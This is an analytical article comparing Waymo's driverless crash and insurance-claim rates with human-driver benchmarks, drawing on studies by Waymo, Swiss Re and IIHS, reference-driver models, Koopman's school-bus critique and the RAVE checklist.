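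Simulation can address severe crashes more directly. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver in turn with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who set off the crash, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This is useful evidence about speeding, drunk driving and inattention, which cause many human deaths. It can't reveal fatal mistakes that only a machine would make, because the sample contains only crashes that people have had.

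## Which human driver to compare with

The comparisons so far set Waymo against the average of everyone who drives in the same places, including people who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Analysts could use other human drivers as the benchmark instead, but each choice has its own problem:

| Comparator | Who or what it covers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Average driver | Everyone driving passenger vehicles on the same roads, in whatever state | Includes illegal and careless driving |
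| Sober, attentive driver | The same people, but only while they are sober, rested and watching the road | Nobody records those miles |
| Professional driver | Taxi or ride-hail drivers at work | Companies keep most of the records private |
| Driver of a new car | People in recent models with recent safety equipment | Owners of new cars may also drive differently |
| Reference driver | A model of how a particular kind of person would react | Has no crash rate, and may not behave like a person |

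Engineers put a reference driver in one situation at a time, such as another car running a red light, and calculate whether it would have crashed.

Swiss Re used a new-car benchmark alongside a general one, which removes some of the advantage a robotaxi gets from being a modern vehicle. Ride-hail drivers do the job closest to a robotaxi's, but Waymo says no public source covers both their miles and their crashes across a range of severities. Cruise's San Francisco study partly filled that gap, though *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* warns that such research may overstate the danger of ride-hail driving.

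### The case against the average

In *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, Goodall (2021) describes a car that crashes at the average human rate as "somewhere between drunk and sober". Goodall concedes that society tolerates some of this risk, since it could require speed limiters and alcohol detectors in every new car but does not. But police still enforce the laws against speeding and drunk driving, and Goodall thinks it would be irresponsible to introduce a machine that is only as safe as a person who sometimes breaks them.

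To find a stricter standard, Goodall used SHRP2, the study that put cameras in volunteers' cars. Analysts had coded 905 crashes and 19,732 short clips of ordinary driving for risky behaviour. Drivers were sober, rested, attentive and cautious in 12.3% of the crashes and, by Goodall's calculation, in 18.7% of ordinary driving. Their crash rate in that state was therefore 12.3 ÷ 18.7, or about two-thirds, of the overall rate. Goodall calls this "model driving":

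| Kind of driving | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|
| All driving | 20.2 |
| Sober | 20.1 |
| Not impaired in any way | 19.5 |
| Cautious | 14.8 |
| Attentive | 13.5 |
| Model driving | 13.5 |

The rows overlap, since a sober driver may still be texting. Attention and caution make by far the largest differences. Sobriety makes little difference here, probably because the study counted many low-speed bumps that did no damage, and alcohol plays a larger part in severe crashes. Model driving isn't the best that people can do, since drivers with a child in the back seat crashed half as often.

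Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, question whether removing one bad habit would make people model drivers. They cite research in which drivers who weren't using a phone were more likely to do something else distracting. This is a good objection to a forecast of a phone ban's effects, but it matters less for a benchmark, which only has to describe how often people crash while paying attention.

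Surveys suggest that the public would also want self-driving cars to be safer than the average driver. Goodall describes a survey of 504 Americans, most of whom wanted an automated car to be safer than at least 95% of human drivers. But 81% also rated themselves safer than the median driver, so it is unclear what standard they had in mind. A percentile would also be a strange target for a fleet, because many people never crash, and a car that had to match the safest 1% of drivers might never be allowed to crash at all.

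### A rough sober benchmark

By NHTSA's counts, about 30% of US road deaths in recent years have been in crashes involving a driver over the usual legal alcohol limit of 0.08%. If *d* is drunk drivers' share of the deaths and *m* is their share of the miles:

sober rate = average rate × (1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *m*)

The 2025 average was 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. If drunk drivers account for 2% of miles, the sober rate would be 1.10 × 0.70 ÷ 0.98, or 0.79, which is 29% lower.

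Removing every crash that involves a drunk driver goes too far, because a drunk driver can still hit a sober driver or a robotaxi. A fair benchmark would remove only the drunk drivers' vehicles and keep those of the sober drivers they hit. Suppose 100 fatal crashes involve 150 vehicles, and 30 of the crashes involve one drunk driver each. Drunk drivers then account for 20% of the vehicles, and the sober rate of involvement in fatal crashes is 18% below the average.

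The exact answer depends on *m*, which nobody measures. The sober benchmark is 19% below the average if drunk drivers account for 1% of miles, 16% below if they account for 5%, and 11% below if they account for 10%. A robotaxi company would also need local figures, because both shares probably rise sharply near bars at night.

The missing mileage matters much more for distraction because distraction is so common. In SHRP2, drivers were distracted in 68% of crashes and 52% of ordinary driving, so the crash rate for attentive driving was about a third lower than average. If they had been distracted in only 40% of ordinary driving, with the same crashes, it would have been 47% lower.

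A stricter benchmark would not reverse Waymo's result for injuries. Model drivers had a third fewer crashes of all kinds than average. If they also had a third fewer injury crashes, Waymo's reduction would fall from 82% to about 73%. Model drivers would need 82% fewer injury crashes than average to match Waymo. For deaths, Waymo's record is not yet enough to show an improvement even on the average driver, and a stricter benchmark would make an improvement harder to show.

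### What a robotaxi replaces

Waymo asks how its cars change the current number of crashes, and researchers asked the same question about electronic stability control and automatic emergency braking. If Waymo's cars replace average driving in a city, they replace drunk drivers as well as careful ones, so a benchmark based only on sober drivers would understate the number of crashes avoided.

A robotaxi doesn't necessarily replace an average driver. A passenger leaving a bar might otherwise have driven home drunk, in which case the safety benefit is much larger than for an average driver. Another might have taken an Uber with a sober driver, or a bus. A trip that replaces walking puts another car on the road, and so does the empty drive to the pickup.

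Since Waymo's injury crash rate is 82% below the average driver's, its service reduces injury crashes if more than 18 of every 100 miles it drives replace average human driving. If it replaced only drivers who were a third safer than average, the threshold would be about 27. If robotaxis replaced all human driving, total mileage could grow more than fivefold before there were as many injury crashes as now. Waymo's FAQ says that mileage would have to rise by more than 80% before crashes increased, which seems to mistake the percentage reduction for the ratio between the two rates.

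The average human driver is a reasonable benchmark for the effect of self-driving cars on public health, but a poor one for judging whether a particular crash was acceptable. The average includes drunk drivers, and people would not excuse a robotaxi for hitting a pedestrian because a drunk driver would have done the same.

### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo's reference driver, NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict"), is always sober and always looking at the danger. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that no real person meets this standard.

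The hardest part of the model is its reaction time. A laboratory researcher can start the clock when a light comes on, but *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) points out that on a road there is often no clear moment when the danger begins. A car at a side street, for example, may creep forward before it pulls out. Waymo therefore treats reacting as a gradual change of mind. The driver at first expects, for example, that the other car will wait, and surprising evidence builds up until the driver concludes that it won't.

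For each type of conflict, analysts mark when the surprising behaviour starts and when it has become unmistakable. They call the time between these points the ramp-up time. A straight line, fitted to real crashes and near-crashes in which drivers had their eyes on the road, then gives the response time:

response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time

If the intercept were 0.4 seconds and the slope 0.7, the model would respond after 0.75 seconds to a car that darted out in half a second, and after 1.8 seconds to one whose driver's intention took two seconds to become clear.

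The model can then brake, with or without swerving left or right. It reaches a maximum deceleration of 8.3 metres per second squared in just over a quarter of a second. From 30 miles per hour, it would stop in about 13 metres once it started to brake, and each half-second of delay before braking would add almost 7 metres.

Scanlon and colleagues tested the model in 2022 on their reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler. In 16 cases, another road user did something unexpected and Waymo's simulated car had to brake or swerve hard. The car avoided 12 of these collisions and reduced the risk of serious injury by 93% compared with the original crashes. The model avoided 10 and reduced the risk by 84%. All six of the model's collisions involved someone turning left across its path, and in three of them it had not begun to react before impact.

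A difference of two collisions is too small to mean much. The stronger evidence is that the car had a lower injury risk than the model in all six, mainly because it reacted earlier. But the model starts with the car's speed and position just before the emergency, so the test can't show whether a careful person would have approached more slowly. In one case the model's injury risk was higher than in the original crash. The human driver had been travelling just below the speed limit, while the model started at Waymo's speed, which was exactly the limit.

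Waymo also uses the model to decide whether new software is ready. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of more than 13,000 simulated scenarios, run before the company began driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix. Waymo sorted the scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict and required the car to do at least as well as the model in every group, both in collisions and in likely serious injuries, so that good results with cars could not offset poor ones with pedestrians. The software passed, although Waymo had made the scenarios with pedestrians and cyclists harder by giving the model faster reactions in them.

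The test covers only emergencies that someone else starts, and it leaves out failures such as a broken sensor. It doesn't predict a crash rate, because the scenarios aren't weighted by how often they happen. Kusano and colleagues reviewed 419 simulated collisions based on events from road testing and found that a quarter were types missing from the library, so they added new scenarios.

### Whether reference drivers behave like people

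A reference driver is a useful standard only if it reacts roughly as the person it represents would. In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) checked two models, neither of them Waymo's, that a United Nations regulation gives as examples of a "competent and careful" driver.

Researchers took 38 near-crashes from SHRP2 in which another car cut in front of a volunteer. They reconstructed both cars' movements from the video, then replaced the volunteer's braking with each model's response. The volunteers had avoided a crash in all 38 cases, but 24 would have ended in a crash if nobody had reacted.

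One model usually braked later than the volunteers, by a median of half a second, and crashed three times. It brakes 1.15 seconds after the other car has moved more than 37.5 centimetres from the centre of its lane, however fast that car is moving sideways. The other model never crashed, but it braked a median of 0.7 seconds before the volunteers, and in one case it braked for a car two lanes away.

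If the reference driver reacts too slowly, a dangerous car can pass the test, but if it is too cautious, it may avoid crashes that no person could, and a good car can fail. The volunteers weren't chosen for their skill, and two-thirds were under 35, so a model of a careful driver should easily have done at least as well as they did.

Waymo's model avoids one of these faults because its reaction time depends on how quickly the danger develops. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey of such models, calls it pioneering because it can steer as well as brake. The model still depends on analysts' judgement about when a surprise begins and ends. It also has an advantage over people, since Waymo runs all three manoeuvres and counts whichever works best, while a person has to choose without knowing the outcome. That makes the standard harder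 for Waymo's cars to meet. But Waymo sets the model's reaction time and then grades its own cars against it. An independent test like Olleja and colleagues' would make the results more convincing, particularly since Waymo has used the model to defend its car's response in a real crash in Santa Monica, where the car struck a child.

Reddy, Nassif and colleagues argue in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (2024) that simulated tests concentrate on avoiding collisions and lack a way to judge driving as a whole. A car could pass thousands of emergency tests and still follow too closely or block a junction. Connected Automated Driving's *Bringing Human Behaviour into Automated Driving Validation* (2026) reports that European researchers are working on models that capture more of how people differ.

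### Positive risk balance

An automated car has a positive risk balance if it causes less harm overall than the human driving it replaces. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), the safety engineer Philip Koopman and Michael Wagner note that people usually apply the idea to deaths alone. They recommend also considering injuries, perhaps property damage, and whether the car shifts risk onto pedestrians and cyclists.

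Suppose human drivers in a city kill 70 people in cars and 30 pedestrians over some distance. Over the same distance, robotaxis kill 20 people in cars and 40 pedestrians. Total deaths fall from 100 to 60, but pedestrian deaths rise by a third. Most of the benefit goes to people in cars, while the pedestrians never chose to use the service.

A regulator could require that no group be worse off. That would protect pedestrians, but it would also block a change that saves 40 lives, and each group would need enough data for its own statistical test. Waymo's record so far doesn't pose this dilemma for injuries. Its cars had 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with 93 predicted by the benchmark.

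Suppose a fleet halves deaths because it never speeds or drives drunk, but once a year one of its cars drives at full speed into a stopped fire engine. The fleet still saves lives overall, but any driver who was awake would have braked. Someone who counts only deaths can reply that drunk drivers also kill people in ways no careful driver would, and that their victims matter just as much.

That reply is right about the total, but it doesn't justify leaving the fault alone, because the company can repair it and keep the benefit. The fault may also become more frequent if the fleet moves to a city with more fire engines on the road, so the past balance is a weak guide to the future one.

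### Koopman's objections

Koopman, who has developed this line of argument furthest, argues with William Widen that safety should mean more than a reduction in net harm (total injuries and damage). Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation*, agree that physical harm is too narrow a measure but think existing definitions of risk already have room for more. They would count violations of things people value, including legality and mobility, as harms. Mobility matters because a car can always be made safer by having it drive too timidly to be useful.

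According to *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, Koopman proposes deciding legal liability for a crash by whether an attentive, unimpaired "reasonable human driver" would have avoided it. If so, the company would be liable even if its fleet crashes far less often than people do.

Koopman's main recent example is Waymo's cars driving past school buses that had stopped for children. Nobody was hurt, so the incidents don't appear in any injury rate. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he argues that they matter anyway because the cars kept breaking a rule that protects children, even after the company had tried to fix the problem. He estimates that Waymo's record on this violation is "perhaps 10x worse" than human drivers', though he calls this a back-of-the-envelope figure. He writes that a person who did the same thing dozens of times would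 probably have lost their licence, and he suggests a points system for automated drivers.

Koopman also sees a problem for the crash statistics. If the fault was new in autumn 2025, the earlier miles were driven by software that behaved differently around school buses. If it was older, either the fault had gone undetected over all those miles or the company had failed to act on it. Either way, the low crash rate had not indicated a problem with school buses.

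A reader of Koopman's post replied that most people commit many traffic violations a day, and that a car that is worse in a few rare situations may still be worth having if far fewer people die overall. This is a fair point about whether robotaxis should exist, but it doesn't answer Koopman's narrower question of whether they should have kept driving near school buses while the fault remained.

### The cost of delay

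The usual argument against waiting for safer automated cars is that people die in the meantime. A RAND study cited by Waymo (Kalra and Groves, 2017) compared introducing automated cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers with waiting years for much safer ones. It found that introducing them earlier prevented more harm.

The US had 36,640 road deaths in 2025. If automated cars did a tenth of all driving and were 20% safer than people, they would prevent about 730 deaths a year, or 7,300 over ten years. Waiting ten years for cars that are 80% safer would prevent none of those deaths. If the early cars reached the same 80% by then, waiting would save no extra lives afterwards either.

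The argument assumes that early deployment doesn't slow later progress. Cars that were 80% safer would prevent about 2,900 deaths a year if they did the same share of driving. A scandal over the early cars that delayed these safer ones by two and a half years would cancel the whole gain from early deployment. Experience on the road could just as well speed up progress, which would strengthen the case for starting early.

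It also assumes that the cars are safer, which is hard to know before they have driven much. Waymo's record now supports that assumption for injuries. At about 15 million miles a month, its fleet has roughly 46 fewer injury crashes each month than average drivers would have over the same distance, so a full suspension could lead to more injury crashes.

A narrower restriction has a much smaller downside. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving during school bus hours, and Waymo refused. Koopman notes that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking software to avoid the buses. Either would have kept the cars on the road and preserved most of the benefit at stake in the delay argument.

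## What the comparisons have found

Studies have consistently found that Waymo's driverless cars have far fewer injury crashes and injury claims than human drivers, usually at least 80% fewer. The gap is smaller for minor crashes and varies more from city to city. Almost all of this evidence is about Waymo, and the company's employees produced or helped produce much of it.

### The first studies

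The first large driverless comparison came from Waymo in 2024. In *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues analysed 7.14 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles up to October 2023. Waymo's injury crash rate was 80% below the human benchmark, and its police-reported crash rate was 55% below, according to Jang. The injury result was based on a handful of crashes.

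The researchers had to decide which of Waymo's many small collisions to compare with police files. In 48% of them, the vehicles' speed changed by less than one mile per hour. The researchers counted a crash as police-reported whenever the federal report listed a police investigation or listed it as unknown whether there was one. This probably made Waymo look worse than it was, because an officer who comes to the scene doesn't always file a report.

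Swiss Re's first study, also published in 2024, used liability claims over 3.8 million driverless miles. Waymo, which worked with Swiss Re on it, says property-damage claims were 76% less frequent than for human drivers and that there were no bodily-injury claims. Human drivers would have had about four bodily-injury claims over that distance, judging by Swiss Re's later study. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have none about 2% of the time, so the result was promising but could have been luck.

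*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, by Chen and Shladover, compares Waymo and Cruise cars with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. Waymo had reported about a million driverless miles to the state's utilities commission, and Cruise about three-quarters of a million. Automated cars with a safety driver crashed about as often as human ride-hail drivers, while Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often than Waymo's. Across seven groups of human-driven, supervised and driverless cars, the rates ranged from 14 to 64 crashes per million miles. These rates are far above any police-reported rate, so they must include many slight contacts, and little can be learned from them about injuries.

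### Insurance claims against newer cars

Swiss Re's second study covered 25.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Jang reports that the study found nine property-damage claims and two bodily-injury claims. Swiss Re compared these with claims against all insured drivers in the same areas, and separately with claims against drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which usually have better safety equipment.

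| Type of claim | Waymo | All human drivers, expected | Drivers of newer cars, expected | Reduction against all drivers | Reduction against newer cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | about 75 | about 64 | 88% | 86% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | about 25 | about 20 | 92% | 90% |

The expected numbers are calculated from Waymo's claims and the percentage reductions. Drivers of newer cars had roughly a seventh fewer property-damage claims and a fifth fewer injury claims than drivers in general, so modern equipment explains only a small part of Waymo's advantage. The margin of error is wide because Waymo had only two injury claims. The exact 95% interval for the reduction in injury claims is 71% to 99% against all drivers and 64% to 99% against drivers of newer cars.

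Claims have a major advantage over crash reports because someone outside the company starts them. A driver who wants a damaged bumper paid for has good reason to make a claim, whatever the company thinks of the collision. But these are liability claims, so a robotaxi that other drivers often hit could be in many crashes but have few claims against it.

### Waymo's results by type of crash

By the end of January 2025, Waymo had driven 56.7 million driverless miles, enough to compare crashes by type. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano and other Waymo researchers, sorted crashes into eleven groups. The largest reduction was at intersections, where vehicle-to-vehicle crashes causing injury were 96% less frequent than for human drivers (95% interval 87% to 99%). Vehicle-to-vehicle intersection crashes in which an airbag deployed were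 91% less frequent (76% to 98%).

Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists or a single vehicle were also significantly less frequent, as were secondary crashes, which follow an earlier collision. Waymo did not do significantly worse than people in any of the eleven groups, but in the rarer groups even a fairly large difference could go undetected.

The study was also the first of a driverless fleet to reach statistical conclusions about airbag deployments and serious injuries. Overall, Waymo had significantly fewer of both.

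As of late November 2026, Waymo's data page covered 271.3 million miles driven through June 2026. Compared with what average human drivers would have had, Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse (55 fewer crashes), 82% fewer with an airbag deployment (357 fewer) and 82% fewer with any injury (841 fewer).

The injury crashes break down as follows:

| Type of crash | Human drivers, expected | Waymo | Reduction |
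|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Other | 20 | 3 | 85% |

These rows leave out about 16 Waymo crashes and 35 expected human ones, probably mostly head-on collisions.

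Intersections account for almost half of the 841 crashes avoided. Even without them, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 73%. The reduction is smallest where another driver runs into the Waymo or an earlier crash pushes a vehicle into it. Among crashes with an airbag deployment, Waymo had 9 head-on crashes where human drivers would have had 13, and 19 secondary crashes where human drivers would have had 30. Neither difference is statistically significant.

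The data page also reports crashes in which an airbag deployed in the Waymo car itself. There were about 13, which is 95% fewer than human drivers would have had. For crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle, the reduction is 82%. So in most of Waymo's airbag crashes, airbags deployed only in other vehicles.

The percentages have barely changed as the fleet has grown. At about 170 million miles, Waymo reported 92% fewer serious-injury crashes, 83% fewer airbag crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes. In June, with more than 220 million miles and Atlanta included for the first time, Waymo (2026) reported reductions of 94%, 82% and 82%. The 2024 study found a similar reduction in injury crashes, 80%, although the company has since begun weighting the human benchmark by where its cars drive. If the early results had been luck, the fleet's crash rates would probably have moved closer to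 the human rates by now.

In its September announcement, Waymo (2026) counts at least one injured person for each of the 841 crashes and presents those injuries as prevented. The number is sound as a comparison over equal distances, but treating it as a count of people spared assumes that every mile in a Waymo replaced a mile of average human driving.

### The insurers' study

IIHS published its own comparison in July 2026. In *Rise of the machines*, Eric Teoh, David Kidd and Luke Riexinger started from the federal crash reports for July 2021 to December 2024 and removed everything that they couldn't fairly compare with a police file:

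| Step | Number left |
|---|---|
| Federal records for Level 4 vehicles | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents, after removing updates and double filings | 977 |
| Actual crashes on public roads with the automation driving | 738 |
| Crashes with a usable narrative | 736 |
| Crashes a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to police | 159 |
| Of these, crashes involving Waymo | 89 |
| Of these, crashes with no human driver in the car | 64 |

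Many of the double filings occurred because General Motors and Cruise both had to report Cruise's crashes, and because the contractor that supplied Waymo's test drivers reported the same supervised crashes as Waymo. The incidents that turned out not to be crashes included cars running over small debris and a parking gate coming down on a car.

The researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police for each of the 736 crashes if the car had no expensive sensors or famous name on it. They always answered yes if an airbag deployed, and usually no if someone complained of pain but left the scene. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases together.

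The count included 80 crashes classed as "yes" and 79 classed as "maybe". For Waymo's driverless cars, it included 25 "yes" and 39 "maybe" crashes, so most of the crashes behind the result are doubtful cases. Including them was the cautious choice, because with only the 25 clear cases, Waymo's crash rate would have been 88% below the human rate instead of 68%.

Some of the federal reports mention police involvement, which allows a partial check on these judgements. The reports mention it for 68% of the crashes in the "yes" group, 42% of the "maybe" group and 16% of the rest. These figures fit the researchers' ranking, although some crashes they rejected did involve the police.

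The team based the human crash rate on police-reported crashes in the urban areas around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin during the years when Waymo drove there. They left out freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not yet use. Human drivers were involved in 4.06 crashes per million miles and Waymo's cars in 1.28, or 68% fewer, with an interval of 60% to 75%.

Waymo's rate of crashes with a known injury was 81% lower than the human rate (68% to 89%). Another seven Waymo crashes were of unknown severity. If all seven injured someone, and none of the human crashes of unknown severity did, the reduction would still be about 72%.

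The researchers judged that Waymo's cars were not the main contributor in 54 of their 64 crashes. The cars had three reportable crashes with cyclists, 19% more per mile than human drivers, but the interval runs from 62% fewer to 3.7 times as many. Companies must report any contact with a cyclist, however slight, so Waymo's figure may include collisions that a human driver would not have reported. In Waymo's own, much larger record, its cars have 86% fewer cyclist-injury crashes than human drivers.

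The four cities gave very different results:

| | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Change, all reportable crashes (95% interval) | Change, injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 131 | 76% fewer (66% to 84% fewer) | 82% fewer |
| San Francisco | 25 | 38 | 35% fewer (4% to 58% fewer) | 76% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 21 | 71% fewer (37% to 89% fewer) | 78% fewer |
| Austin | 2 | 1.9 | 4% more (87% fewer to 3.7 times as many) | None, with 0.8 expected |

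The intervals are based only on Waymo's crash counts. The Austin result is almost uninformative because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there. With one fewer crash, the result would have been about 48% fewer crashes instead of 4% more.

### Why San Francisco looks different

Waymo drove far more miles in San Francisco than in Austin, so a lack of data is less likely to explain the weak result in San Francisco. Its reduction in injury crashes there is close to its reductions in Phoenix and Los Angeles, so whatever is unusual about San Francisco mostly affects crashes in which nobody was hurt.

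One likely cause is that California's state file lacks many crashes without injuries. In the IIHS data, injuries occurred in 53% of human crash involvements in the San Francisco area, compared with 41% in Austin and 29% in Phoenix. If San Francisco's true share were the same as Austin's, its full human crash rate would be about 3.1 per million miles instead of 2.4, and Waymo's reduction would be 50%. If it were the same as Phoenix's, the reduction would be 64%. Austin is probably the better guide, because Arizona has a much lower damage threshold for police reports.

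Geography may matter even more. During the study, Waymo's driverless cars drove roughly within San Francisco, but the human figures cover an urban area that includes Oakland and has about ten times as many surface-street miles. Driving in the dense city is riskier. Waymo's researchers calculated a human rate of 5.86 police-reported crashes per million miles for the county's surface streets in 2022. The rate of 1.56 that IIHS found for Waymo would be 73% lower than that.

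The mileage estimates are a smaller problem. Official surface-street mileage rose 29% in the San Francisco area between 2023 and 2024 and fell 18% in Phoenix. The IIHS team suspected an error or a change in state reporting. If San Francisco's mileage had stayed at its 2023 level, Waymo's reduction there would be 41% instead of 35%.

These explanations overlap, so adding their effects would be wrong. But each makes human drivers in San Francisco look safer than they were, and together they could easily account for the gap between San Francisco and the other cities.

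### Whether the two sets of figures conflict

This table brings the main results together:

| Study | Driverless miles | Outcome | Reduction (95% interval) | Who did or paid for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | 7.1 million | Any injury | 80% | Waymo |
| | | Police-reported | 55% | |
| Swiss Re, first study | 3.8 million | Property-damage claims | 76% | Swiss Re with Waymo |
| | | Bodily-injury claims | 100% (no claims) | |
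| *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* | About 1.8 million, Waymo and Cruise | All crashes | No single figure | Chen and Shladover |
| Swiss Re, second study | 25.3 million | Property-damage claims | 88% (77% to 95%) | Swiss Re with Waymo |
| | | Bodily-injury claims | 92% (71% to 99%) | |
| *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* | 56.7 million | Any injury, intersections | 96% (87% to 99%) | Waymo |
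| Waymo, June 2026 | 271.3 million | Serious injury or worse | 95% (85% to 99%) | Waymo |
| | | Airbag deployment | 82% (77% to 85%) | |
| | | Any injury | 82% (79% to 85%) | |
| IIHS | 50 million | Police-reportable | 68% (60% to 75%) | IIHS, funded by car insurers |
| | | Any injury | 81% (68% to 89%) | |

The intervals for Swiss Re and for Waymo's June 2026 figures allow only for chance in the fleet's own count.

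Waymo's 82% covers crashes that injured someone, while the institute's 68% also includes crashes that caused only property damage. For injury crashes alone, the institute's figure is 81%.

That agreement is closer than one would expect from the methods, since the underlying rates are far apart. Waymo counts 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its own cars and 3.77 for human drivers. IIHS counts 0.28 and 1.51. Both of Waymo's rates are about two and a half times those of IIHS, so the ratio of Waymo's crash rate to the human rate is nearly the same in both comparisons.

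Waymo's figure for its own cars is higher than IIHS's partly because it counts every alleged injury, including a sore neck in someone who then drives away. IIHS usually left such cases out to try to account for the minor crashes that human drivers don't report. Waymo instead adds 47% to the human benchmark for unreported injury crashes. It also weights the benchmark towards the busier districts where its taxis work, which IIHS did not do.

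The studies also cover different periods. The IIHS study uses 50 million Waymo miles, less than a fifth of the company's current total, and its data end in December 2024. The institute also weighted each city by its share of human driving, so Los Angeles had a weight of 41% even though it supplied only 10% of Waymo's miles. Weighting the cities by Waymo's miles instead makes little difference, giving an overall reduction of 67%.

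Both teams found that Waymo has a smaller advantage in minor crashes. In the 2024 Waymo study, the reduction was 55% for police-reported crashes and 80% for injuries, and IIHS found 68% and 81%. Part of the difference may come from human drivers who don't report minor damage. Part may also be real, because other drivers can still bump into a car that drives well. Quoting 82% as the reduction in "crashes" therefore overstates the evidence.

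### The RAVE checklist

The RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist gives readers a better way to judge these studies than how much they trust the authors. A group of specialists wrote its fifteen recommendations after a meeting in Washington in January 2024. Scanlon and colleagues divide the recommendations into three groups: the quality of the comparison, openness about how the researchers made it, and the conclusions they draw. They break each recommendation into smaller items and mark most of these items as required or recommended.

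The required items include:

- dealing with differences in how people and companies report crashes
- using the same units on both sides, such as crashed vehicles per mile
- making reasonable choices that, when in doubt, understate the safety of the automated cars
- testing any statistical claim and discussing the main sources of uncertainty
- naming the data sources and describing the method well enough for others to repeat it
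- drawing conclusions that follow from the research question, and discussing the study's limits

The checklist recommends but does not require matching the conditions in which people and machines drive, perhaps because the data often don't allow it. It also warns that an outcome can be easy to measure but misleading. For example, a robotaxi may need towing after a light knock to a sensor, while an ordinary car with the same dent would be driven home, so comparing towed vehicles would make the robotaxi look worse.

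The IIHS study is cautious, since it counted the "maybe" cases, and open, since it shows how each exclusion changed the sample. It is weakest at matching the places where Waymo's cars and human drivers drove, particularly in San Francisco. Nearly half of Waymo's reportable crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers'. This suggests that the two groups drove on rather different streets, but nobody publishes mileage by speed limit, which would show how much the difference matters.

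Waymo matches places better, and the appendix to its 2025 study assesses the method against the checklist. Waymo does less well on caution. The checklist cites the 2024 study as a good example because it shows results both with and without the correction for unreported injuries, and the uncorrected result gives a lower bound. The headline on Waymo's data page uses only the corrected result. Without the correction, the reduction would still be large, at 74%, and Waymo could easily show both figures.

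The company also overstates its conclusion when it writes that its cars are "already making roads safer". Its data support only the claim that its cars had fewer crashes per mile than people driving in the same places. IIHS is more careful in its paper. It limits the result to the vehicles studied and points out that having a lower crash rate than human drivers doesn't by itself make a fleet "safe".

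The early San Francisco study is the weakest comparison, mainly because it had few driverless miles and incomplete data on human drivers. The Swiss Re study is stronger for defining a claim the same way for self-driving cars and human drivers, but weaker for using policyholders' home addresses to locate human drivers' risk.

Four of the checklist's fifteen authors worked at Waymo and two at Cruise, two went on to write the IIHS study, and another leads the Swiss Re work, so the checklist isn't neutral. Still, its rules are mostly ordinary good practice from epidemiology, and several make it harder for a company to get a flattering result. Waymo says the checklist is on its way to becoming an international standard.

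### What outsiders can replicate

The most serious objection to this evidence is that it depends heavily on Waymo. The company's staff wrote two of the studies, contributed to the Swiss Re research, and maintain the data page. The IIHS team was independent of the company, but it took the mileage from Waymo and the crash descriptions from Waymo's own reports.

Noah Goodall, the engineer who calculated the "model driving" benchmark, calls Waymo "the best of the companies doing this" in Understanding AI's *Human drivers are to blame for most serious Waymo collisions* and notes that its full-time safety researchers publish in reputable journals.

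Outsiders can repeat much of the work using the report numbers and mileage files that Waymo publishes, along with state police files and official traffic estimates. They can also reject Waymo's categories and start again from the federal reports, as IIHS did.

Jang's insurance study covers 648 Waymo crashes, most of them presumably minor, between June 2025 and April 2026. Jang calculated a rate of 5.6 crashes per million miles overall and 10.2 in Austin, the highest of four cities. The Austin rate is probably much too high, because Jang had to estimate each city's mileage from its share of all the miles Waymo had driven by the end of 2025. That gave Austin 7.3 million miles for the whole period, but Waymo's later figures imply that its cars drove about 10 million miles there in the first half of 2026 alone. Monthly mileage figures for each city, which IIHS has asked the government to require,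 would prevent this kind of mistake.

Outsiders have to trust the company's mileage figures. They can't see the video of a crash whose narrative is vague, check Waymo's estimates of how hard two vehicles hit each other, or look at insurance claims, which are private. They also can't confirm from the federal file that a company has reported everything. In 2024, Cruise signed a consent order with NHTSA after failing to fully report a crash in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

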